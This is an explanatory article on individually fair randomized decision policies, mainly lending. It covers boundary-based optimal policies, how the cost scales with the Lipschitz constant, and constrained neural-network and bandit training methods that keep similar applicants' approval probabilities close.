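The policy also satisfies the constraint for two people on opposite sides of the boundary. A straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point h. The probability for the person on the profitable side is above q(h) by at most L times their distance from h, and the probability for the other person is below q(h) by at most L times their own distance from h. The two distances add up to the distance between the people, so their probabilities differ by no more than the constraint allows.

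This makes the lender's choice much simpler, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the feature space. With one feature, the boundary is a point, so the lender chooses a single number. With two features it is a line, and with three a plane. Xue and colleagues leave the case of three or more actions open, because each pair of actions can then have its own boundary.

### People who were not on the list

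The linear program sets action probabilities only for the people on the list. Dwork and colleagues noted that extending a policy from a sample to everyone else is a further problem. The boundary formula solves this problem when there are two actions and the reward gap is linear.

Suppose L = 4, the boundary is at a score of 0.5, and the list has one applicant at 0.3 and another at 0.7. The constraint allows a gap of up to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 between them, so the program refuses the first and approves the second with certainty. The obvious way to treat a new applicant is to give them the highest probability that is compatible with everyone on the list:

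p(x) = min{1, min_i [p_i + L · d(x, x_i)]}

This satisfies the constraint but is wasteful. A new applicant at 0.2 would get a probability of 0.4, even though the stronger applicant at 0.3 has no chance.

Xue and colleagues therefore use this formula only to find the probability at the boundary, which here is 0 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and then work outwards from the boundary. The applicant at 0.2 gets 0, because 0.8 − 4 × 0.3 is negative, while the listed applicants at 0.3 and 0.7 keep their probabilities of 0 and 1. Xue and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is fair to every possible pair of people, and that no fair policy earns more on the listed applicants.

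The policy may still earn less than it could on new applicants. In the example, any boundary probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally good for the two people on the list. A longer list narrows the choice, and how quickly it does so matters for a lender that must learn its policy from data.

### A case with one feature

The cost is easiest to calculate for an example that Xue and colleagues work out in full. Applicants have a single score x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward gap is x − 1/2. Without the constraint, the lender approves everyone above 1/2. Compared with refusing everyone, it gains

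∫_{1/2}^{1} (x − 1/2) dx = 1/8

per applicant. Under the constraint, the best policy is

p(x) = 1/2 + L(x − 1/2)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1.

To see where the 1/2 comes from, let q be the approval probability at the boundary. A person at distance t above the boundary should be approved, but has a refusal probability of 1 − q − Lt until this reaches 0. The expected loss is t times that probability. A person at distance t below should be refused, and the expected loss is t(q − Lt) until this reaches 0. For L of at least 2, the losses add up to

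[(1 − q)³ + q³] / (6L²)

This is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/(24L²). Refusing or approving every borderline applicant, so that q is 0 or 1, would make it four times as large. Xue and colleagues show that q = 1/2 is also optimal for L between 1 and 2, with the same minimum.

If L is at most 1, the line is so flat that it never goes below 0 or above 1. The policy then gains

L ∫₀¹ (x − 1/2)² dx = L/12

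and the cost is 1/8 − L/12.

| L | Cost per applicant | Share of the 1/8 gain lost | Scores with a random decision | Approval probability at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 100% | All | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 33% | All | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1/96 = 0.010 | 8% | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1/384 = 0.003 | 2% | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.9 |

With L = 2, half of all applicants face a random decision, yet the lender loses only 8% of its gain, because most of its mistakes involve people near the boundary, where a mistake costs it little. But a refusal can matter just as much to an applicant at 0.6 as to one at 0.9.

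The lender can carry out this policy with a random threshold. For L = 2, it draws the threshold uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75, so an applicant at 0.6 is above it 70% of the time. This also shows why the policy is best. A fixed threshold at t loses (t − 1/2)²/2 per applicant, so the lender wants thresholds close to 1/2, but the constraint caps their probability density at L. The lender therefore does best by setting the density to L across a range of width 1/L centered on 1/2. The linear program in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* similarly fills the bins with the fewest errors first.

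When L is below 1, the chance of approval can vary by at most L across the whole range from 0 to 1, which leaves some probability over. With L = 0.5, half is left. The lender can add it to everyone's chance of approval or to everyone's chance of refusal, and in this example the two are equally profitable. The overall approval rate can therefore be anything from 25% to 75% without reducing profit. A strict constraint can thus leave the most important decision, how many people get a loan, to the lender.

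### How the cost changes with L

Xue and colleagues prove that, for large enough L, the reward lost to the constraint is proportional to 1/L², up to constant factors, in a much wider range of cases. They assume that the reward gap is linear, that the boundary runs through the interior of the feature space, and that the population density is bounded and never close to 0.

The lender makes mistakes only within 1/L of the boundary. If L doubles, this band becomes half as wide, so about half as many people are in it. The largest reward gap within the band also halves, because the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The lender therefore loses about a quarter as much reward in total.

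No fair policy can avoid this loss. The probability of approval needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1, so some people close to the boundary must have a substantial chance of the wrong decision. The calculation for one feature applies along every line that crosses the boundary, and (1 − q)³ + q³ is never less than 1/4.

If L is 0, everyone must have the same probability, so the lender does best by always choosing the action that is better on average. As L rises, the probabilities can differ by at most L times the greatest distance between two people, so the improvement is at most proportional to L. In simulations with one to four features, the loss from the constraint stayed close to its maximum for L up to 0.1. For L from 3 to 10, it fell roughly as 1/L², both for evenly spread populations and for populations concentrated in the middle.

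If there are gaps in the population's scores, the lost reward can reach 0 at a finite L, which it never does in a continuous population. Suppose half the applicants score 0.45 and half score 0.55, with the same reward gap of x − 1/2. The constraint allows the two groups' approval probabilities to differ by up to 0.1L, so the best policy loses an average of 0.025 × (1 − 0.1L) in reward per applicant. This loss falls linearly and reaches 0 at L = 10, when the lender can approve everyone who scores 0.55 and refuse everyone who scores 0.45.

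When there are many possible outcomes, the unavoidable loss can also depend on how many ways people can differ. Dwork and colleagues consider a setting in which each person has a different ideal outcome, and the loss is the distance between that person and the person whose ideal outcome they receive. They prove that under the log-ratio rule, the unavoidable loss can grow at least in proportion to the dimension of the metric. In high dimensions, a person can have a huge number of fairly close neighbours, all with different ideal outcomes. The rule requires the person's distribution to give some probability to each of those outcomes, which leaves little for the person's own.

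### The effect of other applicants

The best unconstrained policy for each person depends only on whether their own reward gap is positive, so adding applicants doesn't change it. Adding applicants can change the best fair policy, because the constraint ties each person's chance to the chances of similar people. This is why A's chance fell when there were four applicants like B.

Take the one-feature case again, but suppose there are four times as many people below the boundary as above it, evenly spread on each side. The density is then 1.6 below the boundary and 0.4 above it. For L of at least 2, the total loss is

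[0.4(1 − q)³ + 1.6q³] / (6L²)

This is smallest at q = 1/3. Lowering the approval probability at the boundary causes more mistaken refusals above it but prevents mistaken approvals below it, where there are more people. With L = 2, an applicant with a score of 0.6 now has an approval probability of 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.53 instead of 0.7, although the profit from lending to this applicant is the same.

Xue and colleagues give a more extreme case. Two features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance between two people is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature, and the reward gap is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2. Only 2% of people should be refused. With L = 1, the best fair policy approves people with probability 0.7 + x₁ + x₂, up to a maximum of 1. It approves borderline applicants with probability 0.9 and the worst possible applicant with probability 0.7.

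This is generous to the weakest 2%, but the result is much harsher if approval is worthwhile only for the top 2%. The best possible applicant would then be approved with a probability of just 0.3, and a borderline applicant with a probability of 0.1. If the decision is whether to give a drug that helps a few patients and harms the rest, a strict constraint could deny it to most of those few. A larger L reduces the problem. When 2% should be refused, the borderline probability falls from 0.9 at L = 1 to about 0.54 at L = 10, because the band becomes so narrow that it contains almost as many people on one side of the borderline as on the other.

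With several features, the mix of people can also vary along the boundary. If most applicants near one part of the boundary are just above it and most near another part are just below it, the best policy gives borderline applicants a higher chance of a loan near the first part than near the second. Two borderline applicants who are far enough apart can therefore have quite different chances, even though lending to either has the same expected reward.

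An applicant could reasonably object to having a lower chance because of who else applied, especially when the lender has enough money for everyone. The lender could avoid this by fixing the boundary probability at 1/2 and setting the other probabilities outwards from there. In the example with four times as many people below the boundary and L = 2, this would raise the cost from 0.0074 to 0.0104 per applicant, which seems a small enough increase to accept for a rule that doesn't change with the pool of applicants.

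## What goes wrong when a neural network is trained for reward and fairness together?

The linear program finds the best probabilities for a list of people whose expected rewards the lender already knows. A lender that has to learn from repayments and decide about new applicants would more often train a neural network. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, and each step has to account for both reward and fairness, which often conflict.

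### Three ways to add the constraint

Let θ stand for the network's weights and J(θ) for the expected reward. For two people i and j, the excess is the part of their gap that the rule doesn't allow:

e_ij(θ) = max{0, D(π_θ(· | x_i), π_θ(· | x_j)) − L · d(x_i, x_j)}

The simplest method subtracts the average excess over M pairs from the reward:

maximize J(θ) − λ · (1/M) Σ e_ij(θ)

The designer fixes the weight λ in advance. If λ is too small, fairness violations remain, and if it is too large, the policy loses more reward than necessary.

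The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training. If G(θ) is the average excess and b is a small tolerance, the problem becomes

max_θ min_{λ ≥ 0} J(θ) − λ (G(θ) − b)

After each change to the network, the algorithm also updates the weight, now called a multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + η (G(θ) − b)}

Here η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation, which rises while the policy exceeds the tolerance b and can fall once the policy is within it. The tolerance must be above 0 because the excess is never negative, so λ could never fall if b were 0.

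The third method limits how fast the network's output can change, whatever its weights. With two actions, let f be the score for approval minus the score for refusal. The approval probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and its slope with respect to f is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance between people, then

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ (K/4) · d(x, y)

so K = 4L is enough. With more actions, Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a similar bound: if no action's score changes faster than K, no action's probability changes faster than K/2. The two results agree, because two scores moving in opposite directions at rate K change their difference at rate 2K.

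A network's slope is at most the product of its layers' slopes, so a designer can control K by limiting each layer. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) suggests clamping every weight to a fixed range. The bound is often loose. Three layers with slopes of at most 2 give a bound of 8, even if the whole network's slope never exceeds 3.

This method guarantees fairness for everyone, including people who weren't in the training data, but it works only if the network's slope can be bounded with respect to d. If d is a Mahalanobis distance, rescaling the features first is enough. This rescaling isn't possible when similarity is defined only by a panel's list of similar pairs.

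Limiting K also reduces reward. In the one-feature example with L = 2, K can be at most 8, and the best policy of this kind, 1/(1 + e^(−8(x − 1/2))), loses 0.023 per applicant, compared with 0.010 for the best fair policy. The S-shaped curve reaches the maximum permitted slope only at its midpoint, while the best fair policy keeps that slope as its probability rises from 0 to 1. A network could instead output the probability directly, clipped to between 0 and 1, but applicants in the clipped range would have zero gradient, so training could not correct their probabilities.

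### One step of training

With the penalty or the Lagrangian, the algorithm draws an action a_i for each of B people, receives a reward r_i for each, and updates the weights by

θ ← θ + α [ (1/B) Σ_i r_i ∇ log π_θ(a_i | x_i) − λ · (1/M) Σ_(i,j) ∇e_ij(θ) ]

where α is the step size and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The reward term needs sampled actions, because the lender sees the reward only for the action it took. The fairness term needs neither actions nor rewards, since the network supplies both people's probabilities. The lender can therefore compute it even for applicants it refused and whose repayment it never observed.

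For total variation with two actions, if p_i exceeds p_j by more than the rule allows, the gradient of the excess is

∇e_ij = p_i(1 − p_i) ∇f(x_i) − p_j(1 − p_j) ∇f(x_j)

For approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the two factors, p(1 − p), are 0.09 and 0.16. Each step lowers the first applicant's score and raises the second's, but it pushes the second score harder.

A designer might be tempted to subtract the gap from the reward and let the policy gradient do the rest. In a one-step problem this achieves nothing on average. The gap is the same number whichever action the program draws, and

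Σ_a π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | x) = ∇1 = 0

so a constant added to every action's reward cancels out. The algorithm has to differentiate the gap itself. Penalties inside the reward can also backfire in sequential problems, where they do have an effect. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite findings that penalizing a robot's changes of action this way can make its movements jerkier when rewards are rare.

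### Two fair networks with an unfair average

If two policies satisfy a total variation constraint, so does the policy that averages their probabilities. Because of this property, called convexity, every local optimum of the linear program is also a global optimum. The constraint is not convex in the network's weights, so training the network has no such guarantee.

Averaging the weights of two fair networks can produce an unfair one. Suppose the rule allows two applicants' approval probabilities to differ by at most 0.05. One network gives them scores of 5 and 3, which means probabilities of 0.993 and 0.953. Another gives them scores of −3 and −5, which means probabilities of 0.047 and 0.007. Both networks are fair, with gaps of 0.04. The average of their probabilities is also fair, at 0.52 and 0.48. But if the scores are linear in the weights, averaging the weights gives scores of 1 and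 −1, and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. A training run that moves in a straight line from the first network to the second has to pass through this policy, and a strong fairness penalty may stop it from reaching the second network even if that network earns more reward.

Rothblum and Yona (2018) address this problem for a much simpler model in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. The total excess is convex if the probability is a linear function of the features, but not if the probability is a logistic function, the S-shaped curve above. They therefore map the features into a much larger space, where linear functions can approximate logistic ones. The running time is polynomial for a fixed maximum slope but exponential in that slope, so the method becomes impractical for steep policies. It also does not extend to deep networks in general.

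Optimizing sequential decisions under fairness constraints can be hard even without a neural network. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) require equal approval rates between groups at every step, for people with a limited number of possible states. The resulting optimization problems belong to a class that is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case efficiently, so they apply a solver to relaxed versions. With a deep network, the practical option is to train from several random starting points and keep the best policy that passes a fairness test. That policy is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one.

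### When probabilities are already extreme

Training for reward pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, where total variation has almost no gradient with respect to the scores. If two similar applicants have approval probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap is 0.98, but slightly raising the second applicant's score reduces it at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, per unit of score. The worst violations are therefore among the slowest to shrink. The gradient of expected reward shrinks by the same factor, so the reward term doesn't necessarily outweigh the fairness term, but the policy barely changes for a long time.

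KL divergence avoids this. With p for the first applicant and q for the second, the gradient of KL(P ‖ Q) with respect to the second applicant's score is

q − p = 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98

which is about 100 times as strong. The gradient with respect to the first applicant's score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the scores, which is only 0.09. Adding the divergence in the other direction gives both applicants a strong gradient.

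Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found this problem in robot control, where designers want similar actions in nearby states so that the robot doesn't shake. An earlier method measured the difference between action distributions by Hellinger distance, which, like total variation, cannot exceed 1. They replaced Hellinger distance with a version of KL divergence and made two other changes. In tests on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds, the new method produced smoother movement in every case. Undoing the KL change caused the most serious failure, on a simulated swimmer.

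For small gaps, however, KL divergence is the weaker penalty. Between approval probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, the gradient with respect to the second score is 0.05 for KL divergence and 0.25 for total variation. A policy trained with a KL penalty may therefore leave many gaps slightly over the limit. A reasonable design would use both, with KL divergence to close the wide gaps and a penalty on total variation above the limit to enforce the actual rule.

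### Which pairs to compare

A pool of 100,000 applicants contains 5 billion pairs, so a lender can use only a sample of them at each training step. Rothblum and Yona match each person with exactly one other, which gives 50,000 statistically independent pairs. Using all 5 billion would not improve the rate at which their guarantee tightens with more data.

If people differ in many ways, most random pairs are useless because the two people are too far apart for the fairness rule to matter. Suppose L = 4, so that the total variation rule matters only for people less than 0.25 apart. If applicants have one score spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 44% of random pairs are that close. If they have ten such features, all independent, and the distance is the largest difference in any of them, only about one pair in 3,900 is that close.

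Searching for each applicant's nearest neighbours helps, but in high dimensions even these may be far away. Robotics researchers create neighbours artificially. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) compares three methods. The first adds random noise to the current state, the second moves from the current state by up to the distance the robot travels in one step, and the third uses the states that could have followed the previous state. According to the paper, the first two produce states that don't match those the robot encounters. Noise has the same drawback for loan files, since it could create a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The other two methods rely on consecutive states being related, but consecutive applicants in a shuffled dataset are not.

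Another approach, which needs no pairs, penalizes how fast log π(a | x) changes with the features. This limits the log-ratio distance between very close neighbours. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), such penalties typically treat every direction alike. The designer would therefore have to rescale the features first, because a fairness metric usually gives them different weights. Income may count a lot, for example, and place of residence not at all. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also found this approach unreliable in their tests, which they attribute to the extremely small neighbourhood it considers.

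The problem disappears if the rule compares each person only with edited copies of their own file, because this takes just one copy per person for each alternative value of the attribute.

### The worst pair

The average excess can be small even when a few pairs far exceed their limits. If 50 of 50,000 pairs exceed their limit by 0.65 and the rest comply, the average excess is 0.00065. An average of at most 0.0005 does guarantee that no more than 1% of pairs exceed their limit by more than 0.05, since 1% × 0.05 is 0.0005. But an applicant in one of those pairs would still have grounds to complain.

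Kobayashi and Yamanaka replace the average with a tilted loss,

T ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k / T)

where ℓ_k is the penalty for pair k. Large penalties dominate this sum, especially when T is small. They set T to the average penalty in the current batch, so a pair with five times the average penalty gets e⁴, or about 55, times as much weight as an average pair. This change mattered more in their tests than adjusting the weights by distance. Its drawback for fairness is that one mistaken similarity judgement can dominate the training, and it can't correct a pair that never appears in a batch.

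An older method, described in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019), is a form of adversarial training. It alters people's features, mainly in ways associated with the sensitive attribute, to make the model's loss as large as possible within a set limit on the changes. It then trains the model on the altered data. The search for these changes may miss the worst case, and the method needs a loss for each person, which a lender doesn't have for applicants it refused.

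After training, an auditor can look for the steepest change in output between any two people in a sample, but *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) acknowledges that this gives only a lower bound on the true slope. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) calculates an upper bound on the largest gap between the network's outputs for any two similar people. It replaces the network's curved functions with straight pieces that enclose them and solves the resulting optimization problem. If the upper bound is within the limit, the network is fair everywhere. If it isn't, the network may still be fair, because the enclosure also allows gaps that the network never produces. Using more pieces tightens the bound but makes the problem slower to solve.

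### People outside the training data

A network can satisfy the rule for every training pair and break it for new applicants. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes that on a finite dataset every model has some effective L, as long as no two people are at distance 0. That L is informative only if it also holds for people the model hasn't seen.

Rothblum and Yona show that exact fairness does not carry over in general. A small group may be missing from the training data, and the data then gives no sign of how the policy treats it. They therefore relax the rule. For two random people x and y, and with L included in d, they require

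P( |p(x) − p(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ) ≤ α

so that at most a share α of pairs may exceed their limit by more than γ. This version does carry over, if the set of possible policies isn't too complex. The number of people needed grows as 1/(ε_α² ε_γ²), where ε_α and ε_γ are the acceptable increases in α and γ between the training data and the population. Halving both requires 16 times as much data.

The relaxed rule protects large groups much better than small ones. Suppose a group is 0.5% of the population and α is 1%. Pairs with only one member in the group make up 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or just under 1%, of all pairs. A lender could refuse everyone in the group and approve everyone else without breaking the rule.

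Requiring exact fairness can make learning impossible for efficient algorithms. Rothblum and Yona construct two metrics that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Under the first, all people are far apart, so the fairness rule has no effect. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite correct label, so a fair policy can do no better than guessing. An efficient algorithm that must be exactly fair under both metrics has to guess under both, even though a simple and perfectly accurate policy is fair under the first. They acknowledge that these metrics are contrived, and a metric based on a credit score would not cause this problem.

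A network with a built-in slope limit doesn't rely on generalization to be fair, because its guarantee covers every possible file. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) has the same aim, but starts from a provably fair network and allows only training steps that keep it fair. Most training for individual fairness comes with no formal guarantee. These guarantees still depend on the metric, so they don't protect a new applicant whose important features the metric leaves out.

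### Policies that treat everyone the same

A heavy penalty early in training can push the network towards giving everyone the same probabilities, which is always fair but may be useless. The network may then be slow to recover. For example, if everyone's approval probability is 0.999, the gradient of the expected reward is only 0.001 times the difference in reward between the two actions.

Ahn and colleagues let the network learn to earn reward first by raising the penalty weight linearly from 0 at the start of training to its full value at the end. Their method, which penalizes differences between a robot's consecutive actions, maintained or improved the average reward in nearly all of their tests. With PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, it scored 227 on a simulated Moon landing, compared with 221 without a penalty. LipsNet++, which limits the policy's slope in every direction, scored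 135. With a second algorithm, SAC, the slope limit reduced the score far less. These results support a gradual start, but the two methods penalize different things, so the schedule may explain only part of the difference. A lender would also have to check fairness at the end of training, because the penalty reaches its full weight only in the last step.

Another remedy is to cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a series of fixed values and sets the cap at the largest one before the policy's reward drops to 75% or less of its unconstrained level. The cap ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks, so a value that works for one problem may be far too high for another. A cap can also make the constraint unenforceable. In the one-feature example with L = 1, even the best fair policy loses 33% of its gain, so the lender could not adopt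 it under the 75% rule.

### Multipliers that overshoot

Lagrangian training often oscillates because the multiplier reacts to the sum of past violations. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, η is 10, and the average excess in three successive rounds is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The multiplier rises by 2, then 1, then 0. It peaks just as the excess reaches the tolerance, so it keeps pushing the excess down and starts to fall only once the excess is below the tolerance. By the time the multiplier is low enough for reward to matter again, the excess may grow past the tolerance. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares this to an integral controller, a device that responds to accumulated error and therefore reacts late.

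Engineers usually fix such a controller by adding two more terms, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel did the same for reinforcement learning in 2020. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) writes the resulting PID rule as

λ ← max{0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂}

where Δ is the current violation, I is the accumulated violation and ∂ is how much the violation has just grown. The multiplier can then rise as soon as gaps start to widen. A related precaution, described in *CSPO* (2026), is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge steps.

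The PID rule has three coefficients to tune instead of one, and recent tests suggest that the choice matters. *LOCU* (2026) applied the rule to a task with several constraints and found that training was fairly stable only in a narrow range of settings. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026), the problem changed slowly and regularly, and the ordinary multiplier sometimes locked into an oscillation. The policy still satisfied the constraint but earned less reward, and the PID rule recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost reward. *SPPID* (2026) calls the PID rule heuristic and says it is unclear how to include the third term and still prove convergence.

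An individual fairness rule sets one constraint for every pair of people, so giving each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier is impractical for a large population. A second network could predict the multiplier from the two people's features. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the states of a machine, and adds a penalty on the squared violation because training such a network is otherwise unstable. The alternative is a single multiplier for the average violation, but that average can be small even when one pair's violation is large.

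Sometimes no value of the multiplier λ gives the right policy. Suppose training can reach only three networks. Network A earns a reward of 1.00 with a gap of 0.5 between two similar applicants, B earns 0.80 with a gap of 0.3, and C earns 0.75 with no gap. If the limit on the gap is 0.3, B is the best single choice. But reward minus λ times the gap is highest for A when λ is below 0.5 and for C when λ is above 0.5. As a result, λ hovers around 0.5 during training and the policy flips between A and C. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* that weighted sums miss policies like B.

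A lender that uses probabilities can do better than B by keeping both A and C and averaging their approval probabilities, with weights of 60% and 40%. The gap is then at most 0.3 and the expected reward is 0.90. The lender has to store and run two networks, which seems a minor drawback.

### Noisy rewards and exact penalties

Training estimates the reward gradient from noisy samples, even when it can compute the fairness gradient exactly. The earlier applicant has a repayment probability of 0.71, and the loan earns 0.3 if repaid or loses 0.7 if not. If the approval probability is 0.5, the expected reward gradient with respect to this applicant's score is 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025. The estimate from a single decision is 0.15 after a repaid loan, −0.35 after a default, and 0 after a refusal, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16. If λ is 0.02, twice the expected profit from the loan, an excess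 gap with a similar applicant contributes a gradient of about 0.005. The standard deviation of the reward estimate is about 32 times as large, so the algorithm would have to average about 1,000 such decisions to reduce the noise to the size of the fairness term.

Raising λ makes the fairness term stand out from the noise, but it also changes the balance between reward and fairness, so reducing the noise is better. Bian and colleagues first fit a model to past data to predict the reward of each action, then average the predictions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This removes the randomness of drawing actions, but the predictions can be badly wrong for kinds of applicants the lender has rarely approved.

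### Why more randomness is not enough

A designer could also narrow the gaps by raising the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. Nair tested this on PPO policies for two simple control tasks by slightly changing the scores and measuring how far the probabilities moved. Doubling the temperature halved the maximum sensitivity, as the theory predicts. The test changed the scores directly, so it doesn't show how the policies respond to changes in the features.

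For the applicants with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a temperature of 20 reduces the gap from 0.70 to 0.045. But it also moves everyone else's probability towards 0.5. An excellent applicant's would drop from 0.99 to 0.56. And if the first two applicants differ only in ethnicity, the network still scores them differently because of it.

The entropy bonus in many reinforcement-learning algorithms, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, has a similar effect. If the bonus has weight τ and approving a person earns Δ(x) more than refusing them, the best approval probability is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ(x)/τ)). This policy satisfies the constraint if Δ never changes faster than 4τL per unit of distance. In the one-feature example with L = 2, τ = 1/8 produces the same S-shaped policy as the built-in slope limit, with the same loss of 0.023. But if profit depends on something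 the metric ignores, such as neighbourhood, Δ can differ between two people at distance 0, and then no finite τ makes their approval probabilities equal.

### Little direct evidence on fairness

Most of these remedies come from robotics and safe-control research, where violating a constraint means a collision or a shaking robot leg. The mathematics also applies to fairness, but it is uncertain how well the methods would work with a similarity metric for people.

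Fairness researchers have mostly trained for goals other than giving similar people similar action distributions. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses constrained policy optimization to keep the total rewards of different groups close. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) also compares groups, but avoids constrained training because of its complexity and extra settings. It adjusts the reward function instead, outside the policy's training loop, because changing the reward during training could cause instability. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to individual fairness by adding a counterfactual penalty to PPO. However, the penalty compares past and predicted rewards, and two people can have equal expected rewards but very different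 chances of each action.

Bian and colleagues change each person's recorded sex and measure the average squared change in the probability of an action. On data from 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, where the action is to classify someone as high-risk or low-risk, the policy trained only for revenue had an average of 0.33. Their method, which also aims for equal outcomes, reduced this to 0.03, but the estimated value fell from −9.38 to −10.16.

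Even this is a limited test of the Lipschitz constraint. It changes only the sensitive attribute, so it misses proxies and never compares two different customers. The measure is also an average, so a score of 0.03 could mean that 3% of customers would get the opposite classification if their recorded sex were changed.

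## Can a policy be fair while it is still learning?

A lender with no records has to make loans to find out who repays. Its early estimates are poor, so the first applicants bear most of its mistakes. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) argue that enforcing fairness only after training may badly mistreat the people the program learns from, especially if the learning is slow or never ends. Exempting only a small share of decisions from the fairness requirement doesn't help much, because all of those decisions could fall on one small group.

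A lender can satisfy the Lipschitz fairness constraint from the first applicant by deciding every application with a coin toss. The hard part is making better decisions than the coin toss without violating the constraint.

Standard bandit algorithms violate the fairness constraint. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule estimates the reward of each action, adds a margin that is larger when there is less data, and takes the action with the highest total. In the one-feature example, approving someone with score x earns x − 1/2 more than refusing them. If the lender has estimated this difference correctly, with a margin of 0.08 for approval and none for refusal, it approves everyone above 0.42. Applicants at 0.421 and 0.419 therefore get opposite decisions with certainty. As data comes in, the margin shrinks and the threshold rises towards 0.5, so an applicant at 0.45 would get a loan early on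 but be refused later.

### An algorithm that is fair in every round

Xue and colleagues give an algorithm whose policy satisfies the constraint in every round, for every possible pair of people. The lender must know L, the metric and roughly how many applicants to expect. The algorithm also assumes that each action's expected reward is linear in the features.

The algorithm starts by tossing a coin for each applicant. In the simulations, this phase lasts 2√(T ln 4T) rounds, with the square root rounded up, where T is the total number of rounds. That is 1,244 of 32,768 rounds, or about 4%, but 186 of 1,024 rounds, or 18%, so a small lender spends a much larger share of its rounds tossing coins. In the one-feature example with L = 2, tossing a coin gains nothing on average compared with refusing everyone, while the best fair policy gains about 0.115 per applicant.

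The algorithm then estimates the reward of each action by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The difference between the two estimates is the estimated reward gap, which determines the estimated decision boundary.

Next, the algorithm solves the linear program for everyone the lender has seen so far. This step needs only their features and estimated reward gaps, so refused applicants count as much as approved ones. The solution gives approval probabilities for past applicants, and the algorithm extends these probabilities to new applicants by working outwards from the estimated boundary.

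The lender keeps this policy until the number of rounds has doubled, then repeats the estimation and the linear program. With 32,768 rounds, the lender updates the policy at rounds 1,245, 2,490, 4,980, 9,960 and 19,920, so it solves only five linear programs, although the last one covers 19,919 people. Waiting this long between updates increases the bound on the lost reward only by logarithmic factors.

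A bad reward estimate can cost the lender money, but the gap between similar applicants' chances of a loan still stays within the allowed limit. But this guarantee only compares people who face the same policy. An applicant with a score of 0.95 has a 0.5 chance of a loan during the coin-flip phase, while an identical applicant a year later may be certain to get one.

Any constant approval probability satisfies the fairness constraint, so a lender worried about defaults could start by approving everyone with probability 0.1. It would then need five times as many rounds to observe the same number of loans as it would with probability 0.5.

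### What changes with four features

Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with using the best fair policy from the start. It doesn't include the permanent cost of the constraint. With d features, Xue and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, no faster than

√T for d ≤ 3, and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for d ≥ 4

They also prove that when L is below 1 and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature, no algorithm that is fair in every round can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Average regret per applicant still falls towards 0 however many features there are, but much more slowly when there are many.

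| Features | Regret grows like | Increase in applicants needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | T^(1/2) | 4 times |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| 5 | T^(3/4) | 16 times |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | 512 times |

Without the fairness constraint, the rate would be √T for any fixed number of features, because the lender would only have to learn the coefficients of the reward. But the best fair policy also depends on the ratio of people above the boundary to people below it. This ratio can vary along the boundary, so the lender has to learn it as a function of position there.

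With four features, the boundary is three-dimensional, and the lender sees few applicants near any given part of it. With four or more features, learning this function takes longer than learning the rewards. The proof of the lower bound isolates this difficulty by fixing the reward gap at x₁ − 1/2 and changing only the population. It divides the boundary into many small patches, each with slightly more people on one side or the other. These differences are too small to detect reliably, but together they change the best policy enough to matter.

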